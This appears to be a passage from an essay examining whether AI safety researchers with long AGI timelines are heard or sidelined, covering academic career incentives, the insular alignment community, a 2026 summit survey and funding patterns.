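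But people would be leaving academia even if nobody had a view on timelines. The average doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Universities can't afford to train the largest models, and researchers think they need a job in industry to study them. It is hard to tell a student who turns down a doctorate for these reasons from one who does so because she expects AGI in 2031. The belief in short timelines hasn't emptied university departments, which still have plenty of applicants who want to work on AI safety.

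Career advice is also mixed. 80,000 Hours gave Ord hours of airtime to argue that people should still consider doctorates, books and new organisations. No fellowship or employer seems to have asked applicants when they expect AGI and published acceptance rates for early and late dates. There is no good evidence that any safety organisation has turned somebody away for expecting AGI in 2070, and there is little chance of finding any if such people rarely apply.

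### People who work under another name

Some of the missing researchers are probably doing related work elsewhere. AI ethicists, who study present-day harms such as bias and surveillance, mostly don't post on the alignment forums, and a survey of the safety field would leave them out. Most of them never thought of themselves as part of that field.

Researchers with long timelines are also likely to be found in academic machine learning. David Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. An academic who expects AGI in 2080 may spend a career making neural networks reliable and publish at the main conferences without ever calling the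 work AI safety.

The safety field makes it hard for researchers with long timelines to be heard. Its funders, researchers and forums are closely connected, and people often live with, work with and date one another in a few cities. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, requires new members to win significant trust from existing ones, and working professionally in alignment isn't enough. When Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish at machine learning conferences, some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

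Closed networks of this kind can come to treat a shared forecast as common sense. Transformer quotes a team of researchers who thought that studies of AI scheming came mostly from a small, tight-knit community that believed in near-term AGI, and that the work was therefore at constant risk of groupthink. The team questioned the field's assumptions without objecting to its purpose. They didn't deny the danger of scheming, and they wanted more rigorous research on it.

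This reporting is good evidence that outsiders have trouble getting into the network, but weaker evidence that long timelines are the reason. Nobody in the article loses a job, a grant or a friend for having long timelines, and several of the people shut out have other complaints, such as the language researchers who say newcomers keep rediscovering their methods. The network is also a little more open to criticism than the article suggests, since Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer.

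Where a researcher is already known affects how much resistance they meet. Benson-Tilsen was known on LessWrong when he argued for a 2075 timeline, and he got weeks of patient discussion. A professor with the same view who had never posted there would first have to build a reputation on a website that some of her colleagues don't take seriously. She would probably write another conference paper instead, and people who think they have three years left may not read it.

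### Ten to twenty years, and beyond twenty

Researchers whose median estimates are ten to twenty years away are heard. At the 2026 summit, 16 of the 59 respondents gave a year from 2036 to 2045. Ord speaks at the field's events, leading figures respond to him, and at least one person has used his argument to make a decision. It is unclear whether people with such timelines have moved any large grants towards slower projects, because funders don't report grants that way.

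Researchers with medians beyond twenty years are mostly absent. The latest median any respondent gave at the summit was 2045, just within twenty years. If 5% of the people in that network had longer timelines, a random sample of 59 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time, so the true share is probably lower. But the respondents weren't a random sample, and the estimate doesn't cover universities, where such researchers are more likely to be.

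The few researchers with long timelines who take part in these debates get a serious hearing for their arguments but have little visible effect on plans. Benson-Tilsen changed Demski's estimate, but there is no sign that a major funder has changed its programme because of him. By Yudkowsky's standard, that is toleration, so people like Benson-Tilsen are sidelined in funding. This may be because funders considered the case for 2075 and found it weak, which would be a legitimate reason to give it little money.

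It may also be that few people still apply for funding for slow projects, as Benson-Tilsen suspects. Funders could check this by publishing how many applications they receive for projects that need ten years or more, and how many they approve. If they receive many and reject most, they are sidelining the work, but if they receive almost none, the people who would have done it have gone elsewhere or never entered the field.
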